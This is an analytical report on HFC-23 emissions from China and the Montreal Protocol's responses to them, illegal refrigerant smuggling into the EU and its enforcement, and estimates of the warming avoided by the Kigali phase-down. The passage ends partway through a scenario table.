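China's environment ministry did not answer questions from Inside Climate News and Foreign Policy about the findings. At the 2024 Meeting of the Parties, a Chinese delegate argued that countries needed more research and technical capacity. China has told the Ozone Secretariat that technical experts visit each plant every year to check its measurements and incinerator, and that financial experts check sales and stocks. Since September 2021, companies have also had to keep records and prevent direct releases when an incinerator stops.

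Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who contributed to China's draft rules on HFC-23, told Inside Climate News that the ministry cares about the problem and has many people working on audits. He also said his team had found small amounts of HFC-23 at other chemical plants, which might add up to a large total, and called for more monitoring around them. These plants could explain some of the emissions from eastern China. To explain most of them, the plants' emissions would have to be much larger than TEAP estimates and to have grown rapidly after 2014.

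The ministry issued draft rules in January 2024 on how companies should measure and report HFC-23. More than a year later they had still not taken effect, and Hu said that "the companies still complain". In December 2025 the ministry issued a technical specification with standard methods for calculating how much HFC-23 a plant generates and emits. It took effect on 1 March 2026. In February more than 120 company staff and officials attended a training course in Shandong. China's report for 2026, due by 30 September 2027, will be the first to cover a year in which the new methods applied.

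## How the treaty's members responded to the HFC-23 evidence

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted a decision on HFC-23 at each of their last five yearly meetings. Each time, they asked for more information but did not declare any country in breach or define how much of the gas a factory must destroy.

Measured and reported emissions began to diverge in 2015, and Stanley and colleagues published the detailed evidence in January 2020. The treaty's members adopted their first decision almost three years later. The table is based on accounts from TEAP and from the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh* (2025).

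| Meeting and decision | Main requests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, XXXIV/7 | Data on how much HFC-23 factories generate and emit; best practice for controlling it | TEAP report in 2023 |
| 2023, XXXV/7 | A broader study covering other sources | Reports from TEAP and SAP in 2024 |
| 2024, XXXVI/3 | Updated studies; governments' methods of estimating emissions | Updated reports; methods from China, the EU, India, Japan and the United States |
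| 2025, XXXVII/2 | More analysis of the gap; methods from governments that had not sent them | Updated reports; information from China, the EU, Peru and Russia |
| 2026, MOP 38 | More analysis by SAP; voluntary sharing of estimates based on air measurements | Still to come |

### From compiling figures to questioning governments

The first two decisions gave most of the work to the expert panels. That was reasonable in 2022, when the United States did not yet have to report its HFC-23 emissions and nobody could be sure how much of the gap came from missing reports.

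By the Bangkok meeting in late 2024, the evidence pointed more clearly to China. SAP's studies attributed 20–50% of the gap to unreported emissions from the country, according to IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The HFC-23 talks were among the most heated of the meeting. The parties asked "relevant" countries to monitor HFC-23 in the air and study its sources "as appropriate", and to share the results with scientists. Those two qualifiers let each government decide whether the request applied to it and how much to do.

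The parties also changed the form on which countries report HFC-23. Countries must report how much their factories emit, but reporting how much the factories generate is still optional, and the Secretariat does not publish those figures by country. Without them, outsiders cannot easily check what share of its HFC-23 a country has destroyed.

### What delegates struck out in 2025

At the Nairobi meeting in November 2025, the negotiating groups spent more time on HFC-23 than on any other subject, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025). Canada introduced a draft decision, co-sponsored by the EU, Norway and Switzerland. Norway and the EU said they were very concerned that the parties were still far from understanding the discrepancy.

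The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes two proposals that delegates removed. One would have asked the panels for more detail on the "discrepancy between reported and atmospherically derived emissions in Eastern China". Delegates strongly disagreed over whether a decision should name a region. The other would have urged the Multilateral Fund's executive committee to provide adequate funding for developing countries to reduce HFC-23 emissions. The Bulletin does not identify who made or opposed either proposal.

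Delegates also argued about carbon credits. TEAP noted that the market for HFC-23 credits had ended at about the time the gap opened, but said any link would be speculative. Some delegates wanted TEAP to describe the credit scheme's methods in more detail, and others doubted this was possible or helpful. A fuller description would probably have been worthwhile, since measured emissions were close to those expected from reports while the scheme's auditors were checking the factories.

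Some delegates questioned the point of requesting the same reports again. The panels had just reported that their main conclusions had not changed and that more information about emissions from particular plants or processes would be very helpful.

The adopted text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2*, expresses appreciation twice but never expresses concern. It requests work from the panels but only invites governments to act. It invites governments with HCFC-22 plants to explain their methods by 28 February 2026, if they have not already done so, and to report how much HFC-23 their plants generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025. It also invites them to examine their own sources "as appropriate".

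The EU and Switzerland separately proposed, without success, that governments share information on emissions from chemicals used as raw material. This might have filled another gap in the data, the unreported emissions of factories that turn HCFC-22 into fluoropolymers. EIA reports that India objected that countries had no obligation on emissions, and that Saudi Arabia also opposed the proposal. EIA responds that Article 9 of the Protocol requires countries to cooperate on research and on ways of reducing emissions. India had a point about raw materials in general, because the treaty leaves them out of its production limits. But rejecting even a request to share information is hard to reconcile with a general duty to cooperate.

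### Who answered

Only China, the EU, Peru and Russia sent further information in 2026, although 14 parties reported data on HFC-23 production and emissions. The 2025 decision did not ask governments to repeat methods they had already sent, so the low number of replies is less of a concern. TEAP lists ten parties with factories that report HFC-23 emissions. Six of them replied in 2025 or 2026, and they account for over 99% of the emissions reported for 2024. The other four are Argentina, Mexico, North Korea and South Korea.

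A bigger problem was that the replies lacked detail. TEAP says that countries have not described their methods well enough for it to be confident that they all measure the same things in the same way.

The EU's reply contained one concrete result, from a Belgian plant that made fluorochemicals with electricity and had been a notable source of HFC-23. The plant's emissions fell sharply after the source was discovered, and the process shut down in 2025. Finding such sources helps, but this kind of production emits too little HFC-23 to close the gap.

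### Why the parties have found no country in breach

In 2025 the parties declared Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in breach for exceeding its HFC limit by 20,695 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which equals 1.4 tonnes of HFC-23. There is no case against China, although measured emissions from eastern China exceed the figure for all of China by about 4,700 tonnes of HFC-23.

Saint Vincent reported exceeding its numerical limit, but HFC-23 has no such limit. Under the Secretariat's loose reading of "to the extent practicable", a country complies if it reports destroying some of the gas at each plant, and the producing countries' reports easily meet that standard.

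A government that wanted to challenge those reports would need other evidence. Air measurements make a breach likely somewhere in eastern China, but the duty to destroy HFC-23 applies to each factory, and the measurements cannot show which factory emitted the gas. China could also say that some of the gas came from plants that do not have to report.

The Implementation Committee is poorly equipped to find the missing proof, because it works mainly from governments' own figures and could not inspect any Chinese plant without China's consent.

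The loose standard may discourage underreporting. When China's reported HFC-23 emissions jumped in 2021, probably because its reporting had improved, no case followed. A strict limit would make breaches easier to establish, but it would also give companies and officials more reason to understate their emissions.

### What has changed at the factories

The most important change since 2022 is probably China's technical specification on HFC-23 accounting, in force since March 2026. The environment ministry issued it a month after the Nairobi meeting and almost two years after the first draft rules. International attention may have helped, but the timing alone cannot show that.

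The effect of standard accounting will be clearest if scientists compare China's report for 2026 with measurements from the same year. If reported emissions rise towards the measured level, the old reports were too low and the new methods have improved them, though better accounting does not itself destroy any gas. If measured emissions fall, factories are probably destroying more of the gas. If neither changes much, the gas is probably escaping at points that the accounts leave out, or coming from other sources.

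In Mexico and Argentina, the Multilateral Fund paid for the reductions themselves, under the 2021 agreements that make further instalments depend on independent verification. TEAP gives these reported emissions, in tonnes of HFC-23:

| Year | Mexico | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39.3 | 36.1 |
| 2021 | 128.5 | 33.3 |
| 2022 | 31.9 | 17.3 |
| 2023 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The two countries now report emitting 162 tonnes less HFC-23 a year than in 2021, equivalent to 2.4 million tonnes of CO2. The grants totalled $6.1 million, or about $2.50 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, counting only one year of reductions. The comparison somewhat overstates the Mexican project's effect, because emissions there were unusually high in 2021.

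Independent verification makes these figures more credible than a company's own report. But no recent air measurements cover either country's emissions, so nobody has confirmed the reductions from outside the factories. Even if the figures are accurate, 162 tonnes is less than 2% of the global gap.

China's record is a reason for caution about this model, since the gap opened despite China's earlier agreement with the Fund, which also involved verification reports. The Mexican and Argentine agreements are stricter because they set a numerical limit on HFC-23 itself.

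### What the Kigali meeting did

At their 38th meeting, held in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, the treaty's members encouraged countries to share emission estimates based on air measurements, along with any related analysis, and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for further study, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Sharing is voluntary. It could be most useful in China, where the national weather service has stations in regions whose air rarely reaches the Gosan station in South Korea.

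The parties reached no decision on new monitoring stations. They acknowledged that the issue was important and discussed who would run the stations, who would pay, how to share the data and who would be liable if something went wrong, but they could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries. This continued a dispute from Nairobi, where delegates failed to agree on how to refer to "interested Parties" and deleted the decision's whole introduction because time was running out.

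A lack of start-up money was probably not the main obstacle. The parties had set aside $400,000 for studying possible sites in 2025 and $100,000 for 2026. According to a presentation by the Ozone Secretariat, the Multilateral Fund had opened a funding window for pilot projects in June. The EU had also offered €4.5 million (about $5.2 million), which matches the low estimate for setting up five stations and running them for five years. Control of the data may be more sensitive, since a host country would be collecting evidence about its own factories and its neighbours'.

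The members did not agree on a decision, but the pilot projects could still go ahead because the Fund's window already exists and three countries have expressed interest. Without a decision, though, possible hosts have no agreed terms.

Two proposals on licensing, reporting and illegal trade also failed. Cameroon had introduced one in July on behalf of the African countries, which wanted a report on tools against smuggling and an assessment of developing countries' training needs. Canada had introduced the other on behalf of itself, Australia, the EU, Norway and Switzerland. Among other things, that proposal would have had the Ozone Secretariat tell all parties which governments had missed the yearly reporting deadline. It also encouraged customs officers and national ozone offices to share data.

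Although both drafts asked for a checklist of what a good licensing system should contain, the parties could not agree in November even on extra tools for countries to use voluntarily, and they postponed the matter to 2027. In Nairobi, several delegates had already resisted heavier reporting duties.

These proposals would have had little direct effect on HFC-23, because most of it escapes without crossing a border. Better trade checks might still expose undeclared HCFC-22 and some of the factories that release HFC-23 while making it.

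### Does patience work?

The parties have a serious argument for gathering more facts. They usually adopt decisions by consensus, so a text that accuses a country will probably fail if that country objects. Only China can open its factories to inspectors, and it has more reason to do so if the aim is to solve a problem rather than assign blame. In the Nairobi talks on licensing and reporting, many delegates favoured a supportive and advisory approach for similar reasons. Since 2022, governments have explained their methods, Belgium's source has closed and China has standardised its accounts.

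The Ozone Secretariat's official report of the Nairobi meeting describes the panels' HFC-23 studies as a chance to show the Protocol's "agility in responding to emerging threats". By then, the gap had existed for ten years. EIA sees a lack of urgency from many governments and says the emissions raise compliance concerns. It wants far more transparency from fluorochemical producers.

The decisions have had little visible effect on emissions so far. Most of the fall since 2018–2019 came before the parties adopted their first HFC-23 decision in late 2022, and emissions have barely changed since. Unexplained emissions of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year since January 2020 add up to nearly 70,000 tonnes, equivalent to about a billion tonnes of CO2. A tougher approach might not have prevented them, but each further year of study allows roughly another 10,000 tonnes.

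Waiting was also easier to justify when some producing countries did not yet have to report. Repeated reviews have since failed to explain the gap, and further analysis of national totals is unlikely to explain much more. Companies and governments hold plant records that could explain it, but the parties have so far only invited them to share such information.

Governments could ask for better evidence without first accusing anyone. The Fund could pay for independent checks at more factories, as it did in Mexico and Argentina, or for tracer tests like the one at the Dutch plant. Delegates in Nairobi deleted the funding proposal that might have made this possible, and the Fund's smaller budget for 2027–2029 will make such work harder to fund.

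## Illegal HFC trade in Europe

The European Union is cutting its HFC supply much faster than the Kigali Amendment requires. Legal HFCs have become scarce and expensive there, but factories elsewhere still make HFCs cheaply, so smugglers can undercut legal sellers and still earn large profits. According to company reports, legal HFC sales in 2025 were 2% below the EU's limit. That figure excludes smuggled gas, for which recent estimates range from a fifth of legal sales to more than 40% of the whole trade.

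### How the quota system works

Since 2015, companies have needed a quota to sell bulk HFCs in the EU, whether they make the gas there or import it. Quotas are measured in tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Since 2017, the system has also covered HFCs inside imported air conditioners, heat pumps and refrigeration equipment, according to the European Environment Agency's *Hydrofluorocarbon phase down in Europe*. Importers of this equipment, unlike those in the US, must obtain authorisations from companies that hold quota.

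The EU limit on HFCs is about 43 million tonnes a year until the end of 2026 and falls to about 22 million in 2027 (EIA, *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases*, 2026). It must be 94.8% below the 2015 level by 2030 (EIA, *A Concise Guide to the EU F-Gas Regulation*, 2026), and it reaches zero in 2050.

The EU's limit under the Kigali Amendment is far looser than its own target. In 2024 the EU's reported consumption was 60% below the Kigali limit. Even if smuggling had made true consumption twice the reported figure, the EU would still have been 20% below that limit. Smuggling therefore threatens the EU's own target much more than its compliance with Kigali.

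New companies receive little quota and must build it up over time. One trader told EIA that a small firm could expect about 5,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. That is enough for 3.5 tonnes of HFC-134a, or 1.3 tonnes of R-404A, a supermarket refrigerant with a GWP of 3,922.

### What a smuggler saves

The consultancy Öko-Recherche surveys European refrigerant prices every quarter. Its *Monitoring of Refrigerant Prices on the EU market* (2026) uses late-2025 prices from 56 companies in ten member states. EIA concludes from these surveys that distributors paid roughly ten times as much for common HFCs in early 2025 as in 2014.

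Much of the price of legal gas is the cost of quota, which was about €16 per tonne of CO2-equivalent in mid-2025. A kilogram of R-404A counts as 3.922 tonnes, so its quota cost about €63. The table compares the legal price with the average price that Italian traders quoted to EIA's undercover investigators.

| New R-404A, 2025 | 1 kg | 10 kg cylinder | 10-tonne truckload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal price to a service company | €80 | €800 | €800,000 |
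| Cost of quota | €63 | €628 | €628,000 |
| Left for gas, transport and profit | €17 | €172 | €172,000 |
| Price offered to EIA | €38 | €380 | €380,000 |

The illegal seller charges less than half the legal price but has more than twice as much left for costs and profit. A company that received its quota directly from the authorities may have paid much less than €16 per tonne, but it would earn more by selling the quota than by using it on gas priced at €38 a kilogram.

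For other gases, a low price is weaker evidence of illegal trade. The traders offered HFC-134a at €28 a kilogram, against a legal price of €35. The quota for a kilogram cost about €23, so a legal seller could only just have matched that offer.

### How illegal gas gets in

The simplest fraud is to import gas without enough quota. This was easy in the first years of the system, because customs officers could not check an importer's remaining quota in real time, and some had no access to the register, according to EIA's *More Chilling Than Ever* (2024). It may still be common. In 2025 the representative of an Italian distributor told EIA that its parent company had quota for about 3,200 cylinders a year, but that the distributor sold 6,000 to 7,000. Neither company was on the EU's list of quota holders for that year. Both rejected EIA's account.

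Other smugglers misuse transit, a procedure that lets goods cross the EU without full customs controls on their way to a non-EU country. They declare the gas as in transit and then sell it inside the EU. In 2022 Spanish authorities uncovered a network that shipped HFCs from China to Valencia, declared them as in transit with the help of a Portuguese company, and kept them in Spain. Police arrested 27 people and seized 110 tonnes of gas worth €11 million.

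Mislabelling works because refrigerant cylinders look similar and more than 150 blends contain HFCs. Smugglers often label HFCs as HFO-1234yf, which needs no HFC quota. In April 2023, Spanish police acting on information from EIA arrested a trader who had imported R-404A from Türkiye in cylinders labelled as HFO-1234yf. A Turkish company told EIA's investigators that it also declared full cylinders as empty.

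Sellers inside the EU mislabel gas too. Prozon, a Polish environmental group, tested gas from a supplier who was offering a tonne of R-449A at an unusually low price, and found that it was R-404A, which has almost three times the GWP. Buyers may not realise they have the wrong gas until a machine runs badly. Some counterfeits are also dangerous. In December 2025, Canadian authorities warned of cylinders labelled R-410A that contained chloromethane, a flammable and toxic gas.

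Traders also pass off new gas as reclaimed gas, which is recovered from old equipment and cleaned for resale. EU law still allows reclaimed R-404A in repairs where new R-404A is no longer allowed. EIA suspects one Albanian supplier of selling new R-404A in Italy as reclaimed, partly because Albania has little capacity to reclaim gas and the price was so low. Italian traders offered EIA the supposedly reclaimed gas for an average of €38 a kilogram, while genuine reclaimed R-404A cost €70–110. An Italian company that EIA linked to the supplier denied knowingly selling new gas as reclaimed and produced import papers that described the gas as regenerated.

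Tax fraud often accompanies these methods. A Bulgarian trader offered EIA a 12 kg cylinder of HFC-134a for about €140 without an invoice or €266 with one. The difference was much larger than the VAT, and several traders said that gas sold without an invoice also had no quota. One Spanish seller described the gas as "tools" on invoices, and the Valencia network set up a fake travel agency so that customers could pay for gas as if they were buying holidays.

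Inspectors have trouble proving that gas is illegal once it is past the border. EU law requires importers to show that they have quota, but later sellers don't have to show where their gas came from. In 2019 the government of the German state of Hessen surveyed car repair shops and found that about 25% of the HFC-134a they used was illegal. Some 68% of respondents did not know whether quota covered their gas. Since 2021, Germany has required sellers throughout the supply chain to document that quota covers their gas.

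### What undercover buyers found

EIA has investigated the European trade repeatedly, and the routes have shifted as enforcement changed. Its first report, *Doors Wide Open* (2019), described companies importing Chinese gas without quota through Poland and Bulgaria. After both countries tightened enforcement, *Europe's Most Chilling Crime* (2021) found that Romania had become an important entry point for gas from Ukraine and Türkiye. EIA alleged "systematic corruption" among customs officials, according to Cooling Post's *Criminals get smart as illegal HFC trade persists*. EIA gave its findings to the Romanian authorities but has been unable to find out whether any suspects were convicted.

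In July 2021, Spanish police arrested five people and seized 27 tonnes of HFCs from a network that supplied Spain, Germany, France and Portugal. Documents showed that the network had already illegally imported another 180 tonnes. National tax agencies and OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, helped with the case. OLAF often supports national customs services and has contributed to many large seizures.

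For its 2024 report, EIA sent undercover investigators to Spain, Bulgaria and Türkiye. In Spain they found 57 places selling HFCs online and spoke to 12 traders who could each supply more than five tonnes. Nine of the 12 offered disposable cylinders, whose sale the EU has banned since 2007. In Bulgaria, 28 of the 31 sellers they identified advertised disposable cylinders. Traders there said they paid bus and truck drivers to carry a few at a time to other EU countries.

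The April 2026 report on Italy concentrates on three companies. EIA also collected 50 advertisements for HFCs from Facebook Marketplace in Poland. None gave all the seller information that EU law requires, and 18 offered disposable cylinders. EIA treats all 50 as suspected illegal sales, which is too strong for some of them because missing contact details do not prove that a seller lacked quota. The prices are better evidence, since R-404A in refillable cylinders cost an average of €21 a kilogram, a third of what the quota alone would have cost.

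Journalists found similar results. For *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases*, published by Journalismfund Europe on 25 November 2026, they posed as buyers and contacted 65 companies on Alibaba and Made-in-China. About 80% of those that replied were willing to ship banned disposable cylinders to Britain, Romania or Italy. The journalists also found a shop in the Italian town of Pagani with hundreds of cylinders from Algeria, a previously unreported route.

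These investigations are good evidence that illegal HFCs are easy to buy. They cannot show how much of the market is illegal, because the investigators searched places and websites where they expected to find illegal HFCs. Traders may also exaggerate their sales to impress a new customer.

### What authorities have seized

| Source of the figure | Period and area | Quantity seized or reported |
|---|---|---|
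| EIA's database | 2020, EU, UK and Norway | 545 tonnes of HFCs |
| EIA's database | 2023, Europe | About 250 tonnes of HFCs |
| EIA's database | 2024, Europe | About 670 tonnes of HFCs |
| World Customs Organization, yearly report | 2024, worldwide | 160 tonnes of HFCs |
| World Customs Organization, Operation Demeter | 2025, worldwide | 168 tonnes of HFCs and ozone-depleting gases |
| Europol, Operation Custos Viridis | 2025, worldwide | 398 tonnes of fluorinated gases |
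| Reports to the Ozone Secretariat | April 2025 to April 2026, 18 countries | 751 tonnes of all controlled gases |

*Illegal Trade Round-up* (2026) is the source of both the World Customs Organization's 2024 figure and the Europol figure. It was published by EFCTC, which represents European producers of fluorinated gases. The totals in the table overlap, so adding them would count some seizures twice. They are also incomplete. The World Customs Organization recorded 160 tonnes of HFCs worldwide in 2024, but EIA counted four times as much in Europe alone, using police announcements, news reports and its own survey of customs services.

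Operation Demeter involved a record 120 customs administrations in 2025 but seized about half as much as the year before. Seizures depend on how hard officials look as well as on how much gas criminals smuggle, so neither the fall in Demeter's total nor the rise in EIA's figures shows whether the illegal trade is growing or shrinking. Italy's finance ministry said it seized nearly 500 tonnes of refrigerants in 2024, which helps explain why Italy stands out in EIA's figures.

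The treaty's own records of illegal trade rely on voluntary reports. The Ozone Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026) lists 321 new cases, involving more than 751 tonnes, that 18 countries reported between 22 April 2025 and 27 April 2026. Another ten countries reported none. The figures are worldwide and include ozone-depleting gases and cases that are still unproven. Bulgaria reported 239 of the 1,107 cases recorded since 2002.

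The Secretariat says the roughly 3,700 tonnes of gas in those cases are equivalent to about 4.5 billion tonnes of CO2. This must be an error. Even if every tonne had been HFC-23, the total would be only 55 million tonnes.

Officials found most cases of illegal trade through routine work at the border. Random checks accounted for 253 cases, document inspections for 188 and physical inspections for 157, while tip-offs and intelligence led to only 25. Laboratory tests identified just two, which suggests that well-forged labels often go unnoticed.

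Punishments vary widely. Authorities confiscated or seized goods in about 636 cases and imposed fines in about 265, but filed criminal charges in only 63. One importer paid a $25 penalty for smuggling 36 kg of refrigerant. Another paid a $40,000 penalty for smuggling 22.9 tonnes of HCFC-22, less than $2 a kilogram.

### How large is the illegal trade?

| Who made or reported the estimate | Estimate |
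|---|---|
| Hessen's regional government, 2019 | About 25% of HFC-134a in car repair shops |
| EIA, 2021 | Up to 30 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in the EU |
| European fluorinated-gas industry, 2022 | Up to 30% of the market |
| Italian industry associations, cited by EIA in 2026 | Nearly half of the refrigerant available in Italy |
| Everitt, 2026 | 20–40% of the legal market |
| Stuttgarter Nachrichten, 2026 | Over 40% of fluorinated gases traded in the EU |

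The percentages are hard to compare because some are shares of legal sales and others are shares of all sales. Legal sales in 2025 were about 42 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, so an illegal trade equal to 40% of legal sales would add about 17 million tonnes. If 40% of all gas sold were illegal, as Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Illegaler Handel* (2026) suggests, the illegal trade would be about 28 million tonnes.

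Most of these estimates come from groups with a reason to prefer high ones. Producers lose sales to smugglers and estimate their lost profits at up to €640 million a year, while EIA campaigns for stricter rules. The Hessen survey comes from a government and directly examined what businesses were using, but it covered only one gas, one sector and one region, before the limits reached their present level.

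Trade data have not settled the question. EIA compared customs records for 2016–2022 with the imports companies reported to the EU. The customs data showed that HFC imports had risen slightly since 2019, although the quota was shrinking, and the EEA's figures also showed an increase in 2022. HFO imports jumped in 2021, when the EU cut the HFC quota sharply. EIA suspects that some of these imports were mislabelled HFCs, but companies also had good reason to buy real HFOs that year. Customs records do not distinguish mislabelled HFCs from real HFOs, and they omit anything that smugglers hid completely.

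Seizures are small compared with any of these estimates. The 670 tonnes that EIA counted for 2024 equal 1.4% of the 47,394 tonnes of fluorinated gas that companies supplied for cooling and heating equipment in 2025. If the illegal trade were 20–40% as large as that legal supply, authorities would be intercepting 3.5–7% of it. Such a low rate is plausible for goods that circulate freely after crossing one border, but the low seizure total could also mean that the illegal trade is smaller than estimated.

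### Legal supply 2% under the limit

The EEA's latest figures come from companies' own reports and leave out smuggled gas, which the agency says it cannot quantify. Reported HFC supply fell by 15% in 2025, and sales that count towards the limit were 2% below it, according to *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026).

The EU has met its limit only for the gas that companies declare. If the illegal trade equals 20% of legal sales, total sales in 2025 were about 18% above the limit. At 40%, they were 37% above it.

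HFC supply has probably fallen sharply, even allowing for illegal trade. The supply that companies reported fell from 179.8 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2015 to 58.9 million in 2024, according to EFCTC. That drop of 121 million tonnes is four times EIA's highest estimate of the illegal trade.

Mislabelling could make recent progress look better than it is. The quantity of gas supplied for cooling and heating hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but its reported CO2-equivalent fell by about 18%. A switch to gases with lower GWPs, which many companies have made, would explain this fall, but so would some importers labelling HFCs as HFOs.

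### Do measured emissions support the estimates?

Air measurements could reveal a large illegal trade, because they detect HFCs regardless of how the gas was labelled. So far, they do not clearly support the high estimates. In the comparisons from the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, Europe's HFC emissions estimated from air measurements were close to or below what governments had reported.

This does not rule out extensive smuggling. Official estimates start from the equipment in use, which leaks just as much whether it is refilled with legal or smuggled gas, so they may already include smuggled gas that no one has identified. Overestimated leak rates could also hide additional emissions, and smuggled gas in new equipment may not have escaped yet.

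The EEA reports that EU emissions of fluorinated gases fell by at least a third between 2014 and 2023. That figure comes from the same kind of official calculation, so it is weak evidence for or against smuggling.

### What the 2024 regulation changed

The EU adopted a new F-gas Regulation in February 2024, covering HFCs and other fluorinated gases. Its most important measure against smuggling links the EU's quota register to national customs systems. When a shipment arrives, an officer should be able to see at once whether the importer has enough quota left. Importers must declare each shipment's quantity and CO2-equivalent. They need quota even for gas that the seller calls reclaimed.

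Other rules close particular loopholes:

- Only customs offices with trained staff and suitable equipment may clear HFCs or handle them in transit.
- New applicants for quota need three years' experience in the trade, and only one company may register at each address.
- A cylinder counts as disposable, and therefore illegal, unless the seller has arranged for its return and refilling.
- A company that exceeds its quota loses twice the excess from its next allocation.

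National laws must also set the maximum fine at no less than five times the value of the gas, or eight times for a repeat offence within five years. For the €800,000 truckload of R-404A, that would mean a maximum of at least €4 million. But courts may impose much less, and EIA wants minimum fines as well.

The regulation is also meant to reduce demand. Since January 2025, technicians may not use new refrigerants with a GWP of 2,500 or more to service most refrigeration equipment. Previously the ban covered only systems containing at least 40 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or about 10 kg of R-404A. Reclaimed and recycled gas remains legal for servicing until 2030. Further bans cover new heat pumps, air conditioners and other equipment.

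### The first results

Member states had to connect their customs systems from March 2025, but EIA found in February 2026 that Belgium might be the only one to have done so for these gases. The real-time check therefore seems to have still been unavailable in most of the EU.

The servicing ban has had a more visible effect. EIA found that many Italian sellers had stopped offering R-404A openly, while others called it reclaimed or put the name of a permitted blend on the invoice. In November 2025 Spain's refrigeration association warned that the market in counterfeit blends was still growing. The exemption for reclaimed gas keeps old machines running without new production, but smugglers can also use it to pass off illegal gas as reclaimed.

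Cylinder rules are also proving hard to enforce. Customs officers receive importers' documents about returning cylinders, while environmental inspectors check the shops, and the two often struggle to share information. Dutch inspectors have begun working with customs and have made several seizures.

Authorities continued to uncover large cases in 2025 and 2026. Refindustry reports that Spanish authorities seized 48.5 tonnes of HFCs in December 2025, in 4,781 cylinders worth about €3 million. Italy seized 24 tonnes in February 2026, and German officials found 14 tonnes near Stuttgart in November. A separate EU directive required member states to make illegal trade in these gases a criminal offence by 21 May 2026, but some missed the deadline.

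Halving the quota in 2027 will increase the incentive to smuggle unless demand falls as quickly. By 2024, only 30% of the large central cooling systems common in supermarkets had switched to refrigerants such as CO2 or ammonia. The EU has not used its power to require tracing from the importer to the final user, which would address the weakness Hessen found.

### Enforcement in Britain and the United States

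Britain is phasing down HFCs more slowly than the EU, and its customs officers cannot check import quotas in real time either, according to Journalismfund Europe. Official records show £4.4 million in civil penalties over seven years, but some companies have broken the rules repeatedly.

The United States publishes how many allowances each company holds and uses. The EU names its quota holders but keeps the size of their quotas secret, so competitors and campaigners cannot easily spot a company that sells more than its quota allows. The EU is stricter on cylinders, because a US court struck down the federal ban on disposable ones. Smuggling may also have been less profitable in the United States recently, since R-410A was still cheap there in 2024.

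American officials have stopped both large and small shipments. In April 2025 they turned back 4,480 kg of HFC-23 from China, equivalent to 66,000 tonnes of CO2, because the importer had no allowances, according to Refindustry's *EIA reports refrigerant smuggling cases ahead of Montreal Protocol meeting* (2026). In June 2026 a court sentenced someone who had tried to bring six cylinders of R-410A through a Texas border crossing to a $1,400 fine and three years' probation, according to Refindustry's *EIA flags illegal refrigerant trade risks ahead of MOP38* (2026). The fine was about $21 a kilogram, roughly twelve times the rate in the $40,000 HCFC-22 case.

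## How much warming the phase-down avoids

If every country complies with the Kigali Amendment, HFCs will add about 0.04°C to global temperature in 2100. How much warming that avoids depends on how much HFC people would otherwise have used. Estimates run from 0.1 to 0.5°C. The lower part of the range has better support because the highest figures come from old projections that turned out too high.

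For scale, human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C a decade, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). At that rate, 0.1°C of warming takes a little under four years and 0.5°C takes more than 18.

### From gas sales to temperature

Velders, Daniel and colleagues, in *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*, published a detailed estimate in 2022. It covers ten HFCs, 12 uses and 11 countries or regions, but leaves out HFC-23. They worked in five steps:

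1. They projected how much of each gas each region would consume.
2. They added that amount to the bank, the gas already in equipment and foam, and applied a yearly leak rate to get emissions.
3. They calculated concentrations in the air from the emissions and each gas's lifetime.
4. They converted the concentrations into radiative forcing, the extra heat the gases trap, in watts per square metre.
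5. They put these results into a simple climate model to get the temperature.

As an example of the second step, suppose a country's supermarkets hold 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and lose 10% of it a year. This year they emit 100 tonnes and buy 150, so the bank grows to 1,050 tonnes and next year they emit 105.

Countries' reported consumption was too incomplete to use directly, so Velders and colleagues scaled it up or down until the calculated emissions matched those inferred from atmospheric measurements. Their projections therefore start from what the atmosphere contained in 2018.

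### Imagining a world without controls

Velders and colleagues assumed that demand for cooling and other uses would follow population in developed countries after 2018. In developing countries, they assumed it would follow economic growth until use per person reached the highest level in the developed world.

Small differences in the assumed growth of HFC demand greatly change the estimated benefit over decades. Suppose a country uses HFCs worth 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent today and the treaty limits it to 20 million in 30 years. If demand would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it would have reached 243 million tonnes, so the limit avoids 223 million tonnes in that year. At 5% growth, demand would have reached 432 million tonnes, and the limit avoids 412 million. The country uses the same amount of gas in both cases, but the apparent benefit nearly doubles.

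Nearly all the uncertainty in the global estimate of avoided warming also comes from the scenario without controls, which nobody can measure. Velders and colleagues ran high-growth and low-growth versions of each scenario. Without controls, the two versions differ by 0.16°C in 2100, but with the amendment they give almost the same warming because the limits override growth.

### Why the estimates fell

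Scientists projected in 2009 and again in 2015 that HFC use would grow rapidly unless governments acted. In 2013, Xu, Zaelke and colleagues estimated that replacing high-GWP HFCs could avoid 0.35–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The treaty's 2018 scientific assessment projected that HFCs would cause 0.3–0.5°C of warming without controls and less than 0.1°C with the amendment, a difference of 0.2–0.4°C.

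By 2017–2019, measured emissions were already about 20% below the 2015 projection, and those of HFC-143a were about 40% below.

Part of the error came from overestimating China's consumption of HFC-143a. Earlier studies had put it at 6.4 kt in 2013, but later data showed only 0.8 kt. The earlier studies had no export figures and counted exported gas as used in China. China's consumption grew sixfold between 2010 and 2017, in line with the 2015 projection, but from a far smaller starting amount. The European Union cut its use by about 60% over the same period, well before its ban on such gases in commercial refrigeration took effect in 2020.

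The 2022 study took account of these measurements and of national laws passed by the end of 2020. The last column shows the difference between each scenario and full compliance with the amendment.

| Scenario | Emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | HFC warming in 2100 | Warming the amendment's limits would avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4.0–5.3 | 0.28–0.44°C | 0.24–0.40°C |
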